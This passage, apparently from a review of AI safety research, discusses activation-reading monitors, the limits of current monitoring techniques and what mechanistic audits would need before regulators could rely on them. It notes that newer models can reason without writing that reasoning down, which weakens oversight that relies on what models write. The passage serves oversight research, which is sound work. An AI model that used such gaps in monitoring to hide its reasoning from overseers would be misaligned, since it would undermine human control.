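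Anthropic's interpretability team has similarly changed its priorities. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that the team now favours work likely to improve safety within 6 to 18 months over a full account of how models work. One reason is that newer models can solve harder problems without writing down their reasoning, so relying on what they write is riskier. Lindsey says this makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that read activations directly. But the UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) describes many monitoring techniques as new, with poorly understood efficacy and limits. On this evidence, a monitor can support a safety case that has other safeguards, but the case should not depend on it.

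*What AI Governance Needs from Mechanistic Auditing*, an ICML 2026 paper, sets out eight requirements for audits that regulators could rely on, including that auditors validate the circuits they find and check that corrections last and have no harmful side effects. Current methods fail two of these requirements. They cannot locate circuits automatically at scale, or translate circuits faithfully into terms that doctors or lawyers use while stating how much of the model's behaviour the explanation covers. Until auditors can measure that coverage, a developer who reports finding no harmful mechanism cannot say how much of the model the search missed.
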